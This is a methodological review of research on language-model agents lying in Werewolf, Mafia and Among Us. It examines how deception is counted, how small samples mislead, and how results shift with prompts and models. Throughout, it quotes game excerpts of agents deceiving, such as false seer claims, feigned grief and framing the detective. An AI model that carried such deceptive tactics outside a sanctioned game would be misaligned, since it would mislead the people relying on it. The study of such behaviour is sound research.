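# Do findings of deception by Werewolf-playing language models survive changes of prompt, scaffold and model?

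## The game, the agents and the claims about their lying

Werewolf is a party game about hidden identities. Dmitry Davidoff invented it in 1986 under the name Mafia, and Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who their teammates are. The rest are villagers, who each know only their own role. The villagers win by finding the werewolves through discussion and votes, so the werewolves have to stay hidden to win, which in practice means lying.

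Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play Werewolf against each other. The game suits the study of deception because its rules give one team a reason to mislead and the researchers know every player's true role. They report that the models deceive, how often they do it, and which ones do it well. Each result comes from a particular prompt, piece of software and model, and may not hold if any of them changes.

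### Eight players, two wolves

Rosters differ between studies. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), a framework in which language models compete at the game, has two werewolves, four plain villagers, a seer and a doctor. Each round starts at night, when the wolves agree on a victim, the doctor picks a player to protect, and the seer picks a player and learns that player's role. If the doctor has picked the victim, nobody dies. The survivors debate and vote during the day, and exiling a player requires a majority. The village wins by exiling both wolves, and the wolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number.

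This leaves the village little room for error, because the wolves can win by misleading the majority twice. If the doctor never guesses right, seven players are alive after the first night and six after a wrong exile. A second night and a second wrong exile leave two wolves and two others, which ends the game.

The main threat to the wolves is the seer. In a simulation for *Werewolf Arena*, villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games when players voted without exchanging any information, and every game when a seer announced all the wolves and everyone believed the seer. The rules let the wolves kill the seer on the first night, so a simulation in which the village never loses probably simplifies the game a good deal. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) gives more believable odds. Its formula gives the village about a 23% chance of winning with eight players, two wolves and no special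 roles. Wang's villagers agree to vote for whomever a random draw picks, so somebody is eliminated every day, which may be why they do so much better than 1.2%. Replacing one villager with a seer whom nobody may impersonate raises the chance to 47%.

A wolf has good reason to break that ban on impersonation. Suppose the villagers promise to trust completely any player who passes some test. Wang points out that the wolves know who is on which side and that there are at least as many wolves as seers, so a wolf can arrange to pass the test too. If the villagers kept their promise, the wolves would win. Sensible villagers must therefore keep some doubt about the real seer, and a wolf who falsely claims the role can benefit from that doubt even if few players believe the claim.

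In one *Werewolf Arena* debate, the seer, Ginger, exposed Derek as a wolf. Derek claimed a false role and made an accusation of his own, and the village split. The doctor kept suspecting Ginger until another player, Tyler, backed her up.

### One turn of an agent

A language model on its own only continues text. To play a game, it needs a prompt and surrounding software, and researchers call the model, prompt and software together an agent. Everything that makes the agent a wolf is text that somebody chose.

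Suppose the agent is one of the two werewolves on the first morning of the game. The text it receives begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that set out the rules, the agent's role and its goal. The experimenter decides how to word the goal and whether to add tactical advice or a persona, meaning a character or temperament for the model to adopt. The experimenter could also change the setting, since the same rules would work for a company with two embezzlers on the staff.

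A record of the game so far comes next. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a model that could take in only a limited amount of text, so they gave it the latest 15 messages and older ones that a scoring rule ranked as important. News of a death scored 4 points, and a guess about someone's role scored 3. They also had the model answer seven questions about the state of play, five of which it picked from a fixed list. The list for wolves included a question about which player might be the seer "that is most threatening to us". An experimenter who writes such a question decides what the agent will remember and also hints at whom to attack.

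The model then reasons in private, in text that the other players never see. In an example from *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a wolf notes privately that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, and tells the village that Raj's hesitation looks suspicious. The experimenter chooses whether to allow private reasoning and whether to add further modules, such as one that estimates the other players' roles or one that selects a strategy. These modules and the memory make up the scaffold.

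The harness, the program that runs the game, controls when each agent speaks. Xu and colleagues used a random speaking order. In *Werewolf Arena*, agents bid for the next turn to speak, from 0 (to listen) to 4 (to answer a player who has addressed them), and the debate ends after eight turns. The harness also passes messages between players, may repair faulty outputs, and sets the order of names on a ballot. *Werewolf Arena* shuffles the names because earlier agents tended to pick the first or last one in a list.

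The public statement comes last. Most agents write it in a single step, but the game system in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits it into two parts. The system records a structured move, such as a guess about another player's role, and shows the other players an English sentence that expresses it. Experimenters can then change the phrasing without changing the move.

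Every step depends on the model, its version and its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

### The claim of 2023

Much of this research starts from a claim by Xu and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could play Werewolf in free conversation without further training. According to the survey of earlier work in *Beyond What to Say* (2026), later teams added components to make up for the models' weak strategy, including a module that learned from records of human games.

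The games had seven players: two werewolves, two villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. All seven ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from March 2023. The agents showed four kinds of behaviour that, in the authors' words, were "not explicitly preprogrammed in the game rules or prompts".

- **Trust.** Agents came to treat certain others as teammates, and more so as the days went by. Some withdrew their trust again after weighing what had been said.
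- **Confrontation.** A wolf kept targeting the same player, and the guard chose to protect that player.
- **Camouflage.** A wolf wished everyone good morning and remarked that, "as a villager", it had nothing to share. A seer who had identified a wolf at night hid the source and invented another reason for suspicion.
- **Leadership.** A wolf called on the seer to speak up, and its partner urged a vote against an innocent player.

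The study by Xu and colleagues matters a good deal historically because it showed that a general-purpose chatbot model could produce recognisable Werewolf play. Its evidence about deception is thin, consisting mostly of dialogue excerpts, along with charts of trust from two games and average counts of camouflage. The model is also several generations old, so we can infer little from the result alone about the systems of late 2026.

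The claim that the four behaviours were "not explicitly preprogrammed" seems fair for leadership but much weaker for camouflage. Xu and colleagues count night attacks as confrontation, though the rules direct the wolves to kill at night. They write that they gave no tips about the four behaviours while studying them, but the prompt in their appendix includes a warning to every player not to reveal their role casually "unless you're cheating other players", which is very close to an instruction to conceal.

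The false statements might also have been hallucinations, meaning errors that a model produces with no purpose behind them. Xu and colleagues used the rules of the game to separate hallucination from deception. They treat a wolf's claim to be a villager as a normal move, but a villager's claim to have checked someone's role as confusion, because villagers have no such power. As support, they say that a wolf asked why it posed as a villager is likely to reply that it prefers to keep its identity hidden. This reply is weak evidence, because the question already includes the information that the model is a wolf and misdescribed itself, and any competent model can supply a reason after the fact.

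One side result from Xu and colleagues has held up better. They gave records of earlier games only to the village side, intending the wolves to serve as a fixed baseline, but the number of camouflage acts by the wolves still changed. How much an agent deceives evidently depends partly on its opponents.

### Four kinds of finding

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a wrong belief as deception, along with making false statements. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so not everything a wolf says is deceptive, and neither is every false statement.

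Claims about deception by Werewolf agents are of four kinds: whether the agents deceive at all, how often they do, which models do it better, and what form their lies take. A claim of one kind can fail while the others hold, so each kind needs its own test.

A finding is robust if its conclusion stays the same after a change that should not matter to it. Ordering the wolves to tell the truth gives them a different task, so if they then stop lying, that does not show the earlier finding was fragile. But if they stop lying because the prompt says "hidden player" instead of "werewolf", the finding depended on the word "werewolf" and was not robust. The table applies the definition to a made-up case in which an experimenter rewords the rules without changing their meaning.

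| Finding under the old wording | It is robust if, under the new wording, |
|---|---|
| Wolves deceive the village | wolves still deceive at least some of the time |
| Wolves deceive in 30% of their statements | the rate stays within the range that repeated runs of the old wording produce |
| Model A deceives better than model B | A still comes out ahead, even if both do worse |
| The usual lie is a false claim to be the seer | that claim is still the usual lie, even if wolves lie less often |

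Experiments with other games show that a change in conditions can affect some of the four claims and not others. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for work, and they deceived heavily when the instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not increase the share of bids that won. The claim that the agents deceive therefore held under both instructions, although the amount of deception changed. The form of deception can change too. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a resource-sharing game announce their plans, and switching on a disclosure condition changed the mix of honest and deceptive announcements.

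Model rankings are limited evidence of how well models lie. In *Werewolf Arena*, Gemini 1.5 Pro finished ahead of GPT-4 after ten games, which the paper calls too few for firm statistics. Two equally good players would split ten games 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Winning at Werewolf is also a poor measure of lying well, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did best as a villager. The public leaderboard that Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle opened for the game in February 2026 calls for the same caution. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, but success there takes skill at catching liars as well as at lying.

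Li and colleagues have the most useful measurement of how much results vary when nothing is changed. They saved 30 seven-player games at the start of each day and replayed the days unaltered. Because the model can answer the same prompt in different ways, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the choices made at night came out differently. If 14% of votes change after an experimenter rewords a prompt, then the rewording has had no visible effect. When a study runs each version of a prompt only once, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from the rewording or from this ordinary variation.

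A model's behaviour can also change while its version number stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of moral dilemmas and found that the study's main result disappeared in the same model when the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. A single model version's answers also shifted by more than ten percentage points within days. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls for language-model research in psychology to test across prompts, tasks, model families and model versions, and notes that researchers rarely vary even the prompt. Werewolf studies need the same tests, as well as tests across scaffolds and harnesses.

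Even if a finding of deception survives these changes, it may still be unclear where the lies come from. A wolf that claims to be the seer may have worked out from the state of the game that the claim will help, or it may be repeating a move that appears often in human players' guides and forum games. Xu and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by giving the roles unrelated names, such as "pretty girl" for "werewolf". They report that similar behaviour still appeared, but they give no counts, and the game's rules were still recognisable under the new names.

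## How lying is counted, and how far the count depends on the method

Testing whether wolves lie less under a new prompt requires counting lies under both prompts, and Werewolf studies count lies in different ways. Some ask the speaking model whether it was being deceptive, and some ask the other players. Others count everything a wolf says as a lie, search for telltale words, or check each statement against the record of the game. These methods can give different results for the same sentence.

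*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Among Us, a hidden-role game in which impostors on a spaceship kill the rest of the crew. An agent playing an impostor had just killed a crewmate. In its private reasoning it planned "a concise and misleading statement", and it then suggested that everyone discuss which tasks were complete and who had been in which room. A rule that counts everything an impostor says as a lie would count this suggestion, and the agent might well have called it deceptive. But a second model, which judged the statement knowing what the agent knew, found nothing false in it.

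| Counting rule | A statement counts as deceptive if | The rule can mistake for a lie | It can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-label | the speaking model reports that it was | caution, or keeping one's role secret | lies the model does not report |
| Rating by other players | the other agents think so | clumsy honesty | lies that work |
| Assigned-role label | a wolf made it | true statements by wolves | bluffs by villagers |
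| Word list | it contains words thought typical of liars | ordinary game talk | lies in plain words |
| Human rating | readers see signs of deception in it | a defensive or emotional style | calm lies |
| Check against the game's record | the record contradicts it | honest mistakes | misleading truths |

Win rates are also common as a measure, although they do not count statements at all.

### Self-labels in the WOLF games

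The WOLF benchmark of December 2025 makes the most detailed use of self-labels. Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games with the same eight roles as *Werewolf Arena*. After each public statement, the speaker privately labelled it as deceptive or not and gave its confidence in that label. It also chose among four types of deception: omission (leaving out something relevant), distortion (exaggerating or reframing something true), misdirection (drawing attention elsewhere) and fabrication (inventing something).

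The other players gave the same statement a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each player's running suspicion of another was a weighted average of the newest score (70%) and the previous running score (30%). If Emma's suspicion of Raj was 0.4 and she scored his next statement 0.9, her suspicion rose to 0.75.

The wolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The figure most likely to be quoted is that wolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. But Agarwal and colleagues also report that speakers of all roles together labelled 69.4% of statements deceptive. If both figures were right, the honest roles would have to deceive far more often than the wolves. The breakdown by role gives a third picture:

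| Speaker | Statements | Self-labelled deceptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Werewolves | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |
| All | 324 | 235 | 73% |

The villagers' 71% is the hardest to believe as a rate of lying, since villagers win by finding the truth. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers report hedging and cautious omissions as deception, which makes sense because anyone who does not say everything has omitted something. The question probably adds to the count too, as asking a model after every statement whether it was deceptive, with four kinds of deception to choose from, may make it more likely to report one. The study lists as a limitation that self-evaluation prompts may shape behaviour.

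Whatever the labels measure, they barely distinguish wolves from villagers. The wolves' share is 4 points higher, and with so few statements that gap could easily be due to chance.

The totals do not agree either. Agarwal and colleagues give 7,320 statements in their abstract but 7,230 in the abstract for the workshop version. The average of 32.4 statements a game would make 3,240 over 100 games, but the role table has 324, as if it covered ten games. A table of deception types has 710 statements, of which speakers labelled 284, or 40%, deceptive. The overall rate of self-labelled deception is 69%, 73% or 40%, depending on the part of the paper used. None of the tables yields the 31% for wolves, and Agarwal and colleagues do not explain how to derive it.

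The paper also does not name the model that played. If a later team found a different rate, it could not tell whether the prompt, the scaffold or the model caused the difference. The 31% rate therefore cannot serve as a baseline for any test of robustness.

### Ratings by other players

Agarwal and colleagues used the speakers' self-labels as the correct answers when scoring how well the other players spotted deception. They report a precision of 71–73%, which is the share of statements flagged as deceptive that the speakers had also labelled deceptive.

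This precision is unimpressive given how common the label was. The paper's counts cover 1,711 judgments, and in 1,228 of them (72%) the speaker had labelled the statement deceptive. A player who flagged statements at random would also have had a precision of about 72%. A player who flagged every statement would have been right 72% of the time, whereas the real players were right 57% of the time by the same counts (the paper reports 52%).

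Players flagged 51% of the statements that speakers had labelled honest, but only 40% of the fabrications. They flagged omissions most often, at 57.5%. These figures, from Agarwal and colleagues' own table, contradict the paper's conclusion that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications attract notice.

The best evidence that the players could tell the sides apart is that average suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed near 45%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the role table, where the doctor, who is on the village's side, has the highest average suspicion of any role at 60.8%.

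Human players are not necessarily better judges. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined games of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, between people and Cicero, a system built by Meta. The people thought that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies, and admitted to lying in 3.7% of the messages they sent to it. Yet the researchers found more broken commitments by the humans than by Cicero. Which side appeared less honest therefore depended on whether the comparison used perceived and admitted lies or broken commitments.

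### Counting everything a wolf says

The simplest rule decides whether a statement is a lie by the speaker's team. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, state it for the mafia, their game's name for the wolves: "we define its utterances as lies". The rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it gives wolves a lying rate of 100% and villagers a rate of zero in every game, so it can't show whether a change of prompt, scaffold or model altered how often the wolves lied.

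Hollinsworth and colleagues collected Werewolf statements from seven models and had another model judge each one twice, based on what the speaker knew rather than the speaker's team. Their data include 1,673 statements from the wolves' side in which the judge found a falsehood and 1,673 in which it found none. The researchers balanced these numbers on purpose, so the even split does not measure how often wolves lie.

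The data also contain 1,673 false statements from the village's side, all from models that the researchers had instructed to assert a particular falsehood. They used the same method for Among Us, where they note that crewmates rarely lie. That observation is hard to reconcile with WOLF, where villagers labelled 71% of their statements deceptive, unless the label covers much more than false statements.

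Kao and colleagues used players' assigned roles to measure how well wolves lie, since role labels can't be used to measure how often they lie. They ran 35 games with ten GPT-4o agents each, two of them mafia, and took 28 games between human players from an existing collection. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and named two suspects. It got at least one right in 52.27% of attempts on the model games and 58.62% on the human games, compared with 38% and 40% respectively for random guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blend in better than people and so deceive better.

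Other explanations, which don't require the wolves to lie well, are at least as plausible. The model games averaged 269 messages of 110 words each, or about 29,500 words a game, while the human games averaged 73 messages of six words each, or about 430. A detector might do worse on the model games because it has about 70 times as much text to process, or because agents running on the same model all sound alike.

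### Word lists, raters and classifiers

Cui and colleagues are more careful about what they infer from a player's assigned role. In their November 2026 study, they analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. They did not check whether any statement was true, and they describe their results as differences in language between roles, not as signs of lying.

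Each game had 12 players: three ordinary wolves, a wolf king (who can shoot someone when he dies), four ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard. Cui and colleagues compared 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out the special roles because a difference in wording might then come from the role rather than from deceit; a seer, for example, has inspections to report. They also adjusted for the length of the statement and for the model that produced it, since models differ in style.

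The first method was a word list with 12 categories, such as certainty, aggression and trust. A statement's score in a category is roughly the number of matching words per 100. Wolves scored higher than villagers on both certainty (by 0.074) and uncertainty (by 0.072), and lower on aggression. The increase in both certainty and uncertainty fits poorly with any theory that liars sound either sure of themselves or evasive.

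Wolves also used more emotional language, by 0.139, or about one extra match in every 700 words. Almost all of this difference, which had looked like one of the strongest results, came from one word, *tai*, the Chinese for "too". When Cui and colleagues deleted the words in the category one at a time, removing *tai* cut the difference from +0.139 to +0.002, while removing any of the other 12 words left it between +0.134 and +0.146. Deleting *tai* also removed the emotion effect in their separate prompt experiment.

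*Tai* has little to do with emotion in this game. One wolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", a villager used it to call a vote absurd, and another wolf used it to say that something "does not really support" an explanation. Wolves did use *tai* more often, so the original result was probably real as a finding about vocabulary, but it gives no reason to think that wolves spoke more emotionally.

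Human ratings hold up somewhat better. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game rated 392 of the statements from 0 to 3 on six traits, without seeing the speaker's role or model. Wolves scored higher on four of them:

- over-explaining in self-defence, by 0.417
- presenting oneself as trustworthy, by 0.318
- talking about oneself, by 0.256
- emotional emphasis, by 0.190

The raters agreed closely with one another but not with the word list. Their scores for emotional emphasis had a correlation of only 0.157 with the word list's scores for emotional language, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The wolves also used more words of certainty, but the raters found no clear difference between the roles in unfounded certainty. A word list can't measure unfounded certainty, because that depends on whether the speaker has grounds for being sure.

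Even so, these ratings are not a count of lies, because an accused villager may over-explain and a wolf whom nobody suspects has no need to. Cui and colleagues also chose most of the traits after an earlier round of scoring by language models, so they treat the results as exploratory.

Cui and colleagues used that earlier round for a small test of how much the wording of a rating scale matters. They reworded the instructions for the language-model raters and had them score 200 statements again. Scores changed by an average of 0.176 on the scale from 0 to 3, nearly as much as the 0.190 by which human raters scored wolves above villagers on emotional emphasis. Self-reference was the least stable trait, with changed scores for 53 statements.

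The two numbers measure different things, since some scores may have gone up and others down without changing the gap between wolves and villagers. But if one study scores an old prompt with one rubric and another scores a new prompt with a different rubric, a difference of 0.2 between their results could come entirely from the rubrics.

Another common method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two groups apart. High accuracy does not necessarily mean that the classifier has learned to recognise lying. Cui and colleagues' classifiers separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same kind of classifier separated seers, witches, hunters and guards from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although all of these players are on the same side and none has a wolf's reason to deceive.

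This is the most useful control in the study, and other work on detecting lies in Werewolf should copy it. If a method separates two honest roles as well as it separates wolves from villagers, its success with wolves is no evidence that it detects deception. Both figures would probably be lower on games the classifier has never seen, because statements from the same game could appear in both the training and test data.

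Language models do worse when they have to judge a single statement. Given two examples from each side, five models told ordinary wolves from ordinary villagers 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Checking what was said

The most direct method is to compare a statement with the facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes: the text it was given clearly states the fact, the model gives a different answer once the incentive to lie is gone, or its training required it to learn the fact.

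Part of this definition is easy to apply in Werewolf because a wolf's prompt includes its role, so a wolf that says "I'm a villager" is knowingly stating a falsehood. A villager who wrongly accuses Raj of being a wolf also says something false, but not knowingly. The definition deliberately excludes misleading truths, so it would not count the impostor's harmless-sounding suggestion in Among Us.

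A check that ignores what the speaker believed will count honest mistakes as lies. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 270 games in the style of Among Us with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with one impostor among six players. A language model picked out each factual claim from the discussion, such as where a player had been, and a program compared it with the game's log. A human reviewer agreed with 199 of 200 results.

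Of honest players' checkable claims about places and sightings, 15.1% were false, compared with 22.1% of all checkable claims by impostors. The comparison is approximate because the two figures cover slightly different sets of claims. But if impostors misremember about as often as everyone else, most of their false claims would be mistakes rather than lies, and reporting only the 22.1% figure would greatly overstate how much they lied.

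The number of claims counted also depends on which model extracts them. In the same set of games, GPT-5.5 found 60.4 claims per game and Claude Opus 4.7 found 71.6.

Werewolf has no map, so there is less to check, but the harness records every role, night action and vote. A program could use that record to test role claims, reported inspections and statements about who voted for whom. These include the lies that matter most to the outcome. Suspicions and insinuations would still require judgment.

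The count also depends on the categories a judge can choose from. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Google's Gemini sorted statements from 1,100 games of Among Us, all played by Llama 3.2. It classed 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or non-committal talk that misleads, and only 2.2% as falsification. The study concludes that the agents prefer ambiguity to outright lies.

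However, the study's table of categories has an entry for unreadable output but none for honest statements. By the study's own count, 98% of what the agents said was a request or proposal, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." If Gemini had to label such a sentence as some form of deception, equivocation was the natural choice. The low share of outright falsehoods may well be right, but the 91.2% labelled as equivocation could be mostly ordinary conversation.

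Gemini gave the same label in all three runs for 87.2% of the statements. But it had no way to answer "honest", so it could have mislabeled honest statements the same way each time. Two human coders who labeled a sample of 50 statements agreed with each other 73% of the time.

### Wins, and how many games a comparison needs

Many studies avoid these problems by counting wins, which requires no judge, but wins show little about what players said. In Yuan and colleagues' games, GPT-5.5 had the highest win rate on the honest side, 81.1%, but 16.4% of its claims about places and sightings were false. In the 1,100 games with Llama 3.2, the kind of deception did not predict who won.

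Wins have a second weakness, which is that each game provides only one. Suppose wolves win 18 of 30 games under one prompt and 12 of 30 under another. The win rates are 60% and 40%, and a gap of 20 points looks large. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary if the experiment were repeated, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.126, or 12.6 points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so here it runs from about −5 to +45 points. Thirty games per prompt are too few to tell whether the first prompt more than doubles the wolves' chances or slightly reduces them.

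To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, a researcher would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 95 games under each prompt.

With 30 games under each prompt, an experimenter has only about a 35% chance of detecting a real effect. Smaller effects need far more games, with about 390 under each prompt needed to tell 55% from 45%.

If a team changes the prompt, plays 30 games and finds no significant difference, the original finding may seem robust only because the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

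Kao and colleagues' comparison of models with humans has the same problem. The detector's success rates for the two groups differ by 6 points, and even if all its attempts were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −8 to +20. The attempts were not independent, because the detector read the same game after each day of play, up to four times. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the data do not establish that the models were harder to catch.

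Counting statements instead of wins gives a larger sample, but less additional information than the count suggests, because statements from the same game resemble each other. A wolf who has claimed to be the seer on the first day will go on defending the claim, and one early accusation can put everyone on the defensive. Thirty games with 32 statements each provide 960 statements, but if the correlation between statements in the same game were only 0.1, these would carry about as much information as 234 independent ones. Cui and colleagues allow for this by treating the game as the unit when they compute their intervals.

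## The wording of the system prompt and the goal it assigns

A simple test of robustness is to change the system prompt and count the lies again by the same method. If the change is only a paraphrase, the agents should play no differently, apart from the variation between repeated runs. For example, "The wolves win once they equal the other players in number" could become "the wolves' side wins as soon as half the survivors are wolves". A new goal, however, should change how an agent plays. Suppose a wolf is told to get its own team exiled. If it still claims to be the seer whenever someone accuses it, it is probably repeating a familiar move whether or not the move helps.

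Many prompt changes fall between rewording the prompt and changing the goal. Adding "avoid suspicion" to a wolf's prompt keeps the same win condition but tells the wolf part of the strategy. If wolves then lie more, the extra lies come from the advice, and a study that used only the longer prompt would overstate how much its agents deceive on their own.

### How much the prompts give away

The barest prompt is in Costa and Vicente's *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which studies Mini-Mafia, a four-player game with one mafioso (the wolf), one detective (the seer) and two villagers. Their usual prompt is about 800 words long, but for one experiment they cut it to 12 words, followed by a record of what the player knows, including its role. *Rules for Agents*, the instructions for a tournament of Werewolf agents, sets out the rules and each role's goal. At the other extreme, *Team 14 submission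 for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes an entry to that tournament whose programmers wrote its lies in advance.

| The prompt or program supplies | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The game's name and the role | Costa and Vicente, short prompt | "you're playing Mafia with", "the mafioso" |
| The rules and the wolves' goal | *Rules for Agents* | wolves "aim to eliminate the villagers" |
| An instruction to avoid suspicion | Cui and colleagues | "you need to speak to avoid suspicion" |
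| An instruction to mislead | Costa and Vicente, full prompt | "blend in, spread doubt, and mislead the town" |
| An instruction to mislead | Agarwal and colleagues, describing WOLF's prompts | "must conceal their identities and mislead others" |
| A named tactic | *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* | the player "is one of the 2 Seers" |

Team 14's programmers, rather than a language model, devised the claim, which was false because the game had only one seer. The lie worked well, with the agent finishing first in a preliminary tournament and fifth in the final. In the final, the top teams' agents summarised other players' messages, which removed much of what the programmers called their "gaslighting".

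*Werewolf Arena* probably belongs near the bottom of the table. Its wolf prompts are in a code repository rather than in the paper, but *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) describes the framework's prompts as containing "predefined strategies to guide decision-making". The bidding options also steer the players. The highest bid is for answering a direct address, and players whom the previous speaker had mentioned chose it about 40% of the time. An accused wolf that makes this bid to defend itself may have judged that silence would look bad, or it may just have picked the option that described its situation.

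### Lying without an instruction to lie

Agarwal and colleagues write that deception in WOLF emerges "naturally from role incentives rather than arbitrary instructions", but a few lines earlier they describe the prompts as requiring wolves to conceal and mislead. It would be fairer to say that the prompts, as described, don't specify which lies to tell or when. The agents may well choose their own lies, but the decision to deceive comes at least partly from the prompt.

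WOLF's self-labels can't show where the deception comes from. In the same description, villagers stay "transparent", but they labelled nearly as many of their own statements deceptive as wolves did.

A direct test would delete the instruction to conceal and mislead, keep the win condition, and measure whether wolves still lied as often. The ablation in the WOLF study instead replaced the model's judgments with fixed rules to check that the software computed its scores correctly.

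Costa and Vicente's short prompt comes close to the missing test. In one game they print, Claude Sonnet 4 played the mafioso, and its record showed that it had killed Charlie. It opened with "I can't believe Charlie is dead!" and asked who could have done it. When the detective exposed it, it called his timing suspicious, and the village arrested the detective instead. The prompt's 12 words included no instruction to do any of this, but they included the name of the game, and a model trained on text about Mafia has learned how a mafioso behaves. One chosen example also can't show how often models lie under such a prompt.

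Agents in other games also deceive without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, they did so even when the prompt did not permit lying. Explicit permission mainly added bluffing and diversion, not direct betrayal. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources under prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. They counted deception in 28.65% of messages when the agents' goals fully agreed, 21.65% when the agents competed, and 19.31% when their goals were mixed.

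If incentives were the main cause of deception, the competing agents should have deceived most, but they did not. Either the models mislead for reasons unrelated to their goals, or the count includes much that isn't strategic lying. Both possibilities weaken the idea that deception simply follows from a role's incentives.

### From 800 words to 12

Costa and Vicente also used the short prompt to test whether their ranking of deceivers held. To score a model, they had it play the mafioso while a second model played both the detective and the surviving villager. They repeated this with five different second models and measured how far the mafioso's win rate was above or below the average for the ten models they compared.

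The scores under the two prompts had a correlation of 0.5 ± 0.2, so the scores under one prompt account for only about a quarter of the variation in the scores under the other. The caption to the paper's chart calls the rankings "highly consistent", but the text says, more accurately, that they depend on the prompt. The correlation is also based on only ten models. If they were a random sample of models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

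The wording may not explain all of the disagreement. All players share one prompt template, so the detective and the villager also lost their rules, and a mafioso might win more often simply because the villager had become easier to fool. Chance also contributes, and Costa and Vicente do not report how closely two runs with the same prompt agree. When they kept the short prompt and extended the discussion from two rounds to eight, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.6 ± 0.2, barely higher than when they changed the prompt.

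Deleting the rules and the advice changes the prompt much more than a paraphrase would, and Costa and Vicente call its effect an upper bound on sensitivity to the prompt. Even so, a paper that claims one model deceives better than another should include the prompt used in the comparison.

### Three prompts at the same point in a game

In ordinary games, changing the prompt alters the first statement, which alters the replies, and the games soon have little in common. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by having models write a single statement at a fixed point in a recorded game.

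1. They chose 200 points, from 111 games, at which an ordinary villager had been about to speak. All were in the second round or later.
2. They showed the model up to eight of the preceding public statements, with the speakers identified only by seat number.
3. They added one of three descriptions of the player: an ordinary villager, a wolf who wishes to speak as an ordinary villager, or a wolf who needs to avoid suspicion.
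4. Six models wrote one statement at each point under each description, which made 200 × 6 × 3 = 3,600 statements.
5. They scored the statements with their word list and subtracted the villager version's score from each wolf version's, for the same model and the same point.

The table gives the average changes, with 95% intervals. The units are roughly matching words per 100.

| Description, compared with villager | Certainty | Emotional wording | Emotional wording without *tai* |
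|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf speaking as a villager | +0.164 (0.119 to 0.209) | +0.095 (0.071 to 0.120) | −0.003 (−0.022 to 0.017) |
| Wolf avoiding suspicion | +0.178 (0.132 to 0.224) | +0.064 (0.037 to 0.089) | −0.024 (−0.044 to −0.005) |

The increase in certainty is clear but small, at about one extra word in every 600. It is in the same direction as the difference between wolves and villagers in the full games. The result for emotional wording again depends on the word *tai* ("too"). Without that word, the second wolf description slightly lowers the emotional wording score.

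The experiment can't show whether the wolf identity or the speaking goal caused these changes, because every wolf had a speaking goal and the villager had none. Separating the two would take at least two more descriptions, one of a wolf with no speaking goal and one of a villager who needs to avoid suspicion. The second is natural, since villagers don't want to be exiled either. If such villagers also sounded more certain, the goal would explain at least part of the effect.

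Only the villager's description also included the remark that the player "can reason only from public utterances". This remark could have raised the villagers' score for logical reasoning, which may explain why the full games and the experiment gave opposite results. In the full games wolves used more words of logical reasoning than villagers (+0.056), but in the experiment both wolf descriptions lowered the score, by 0.043 and 0.072.

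These wolves also differ from wolves in a real game in two ways. The prompt did not name their teammates, so they had only their own role to hide. It also told every player not to output "identity declarations", which was presumably meant to stop models from announcing their assigned role but may also have discouraged false role claims. Like the rest of the study, the experiment measures style and gives no deception rate.

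The intervals understate the uncertainty about wolf prompts in general. Cui and colleagues computed them by repeatedly resampling the 111 games, so they show how much the result might change with other games, but not with other wordings, because each description had only one wording.

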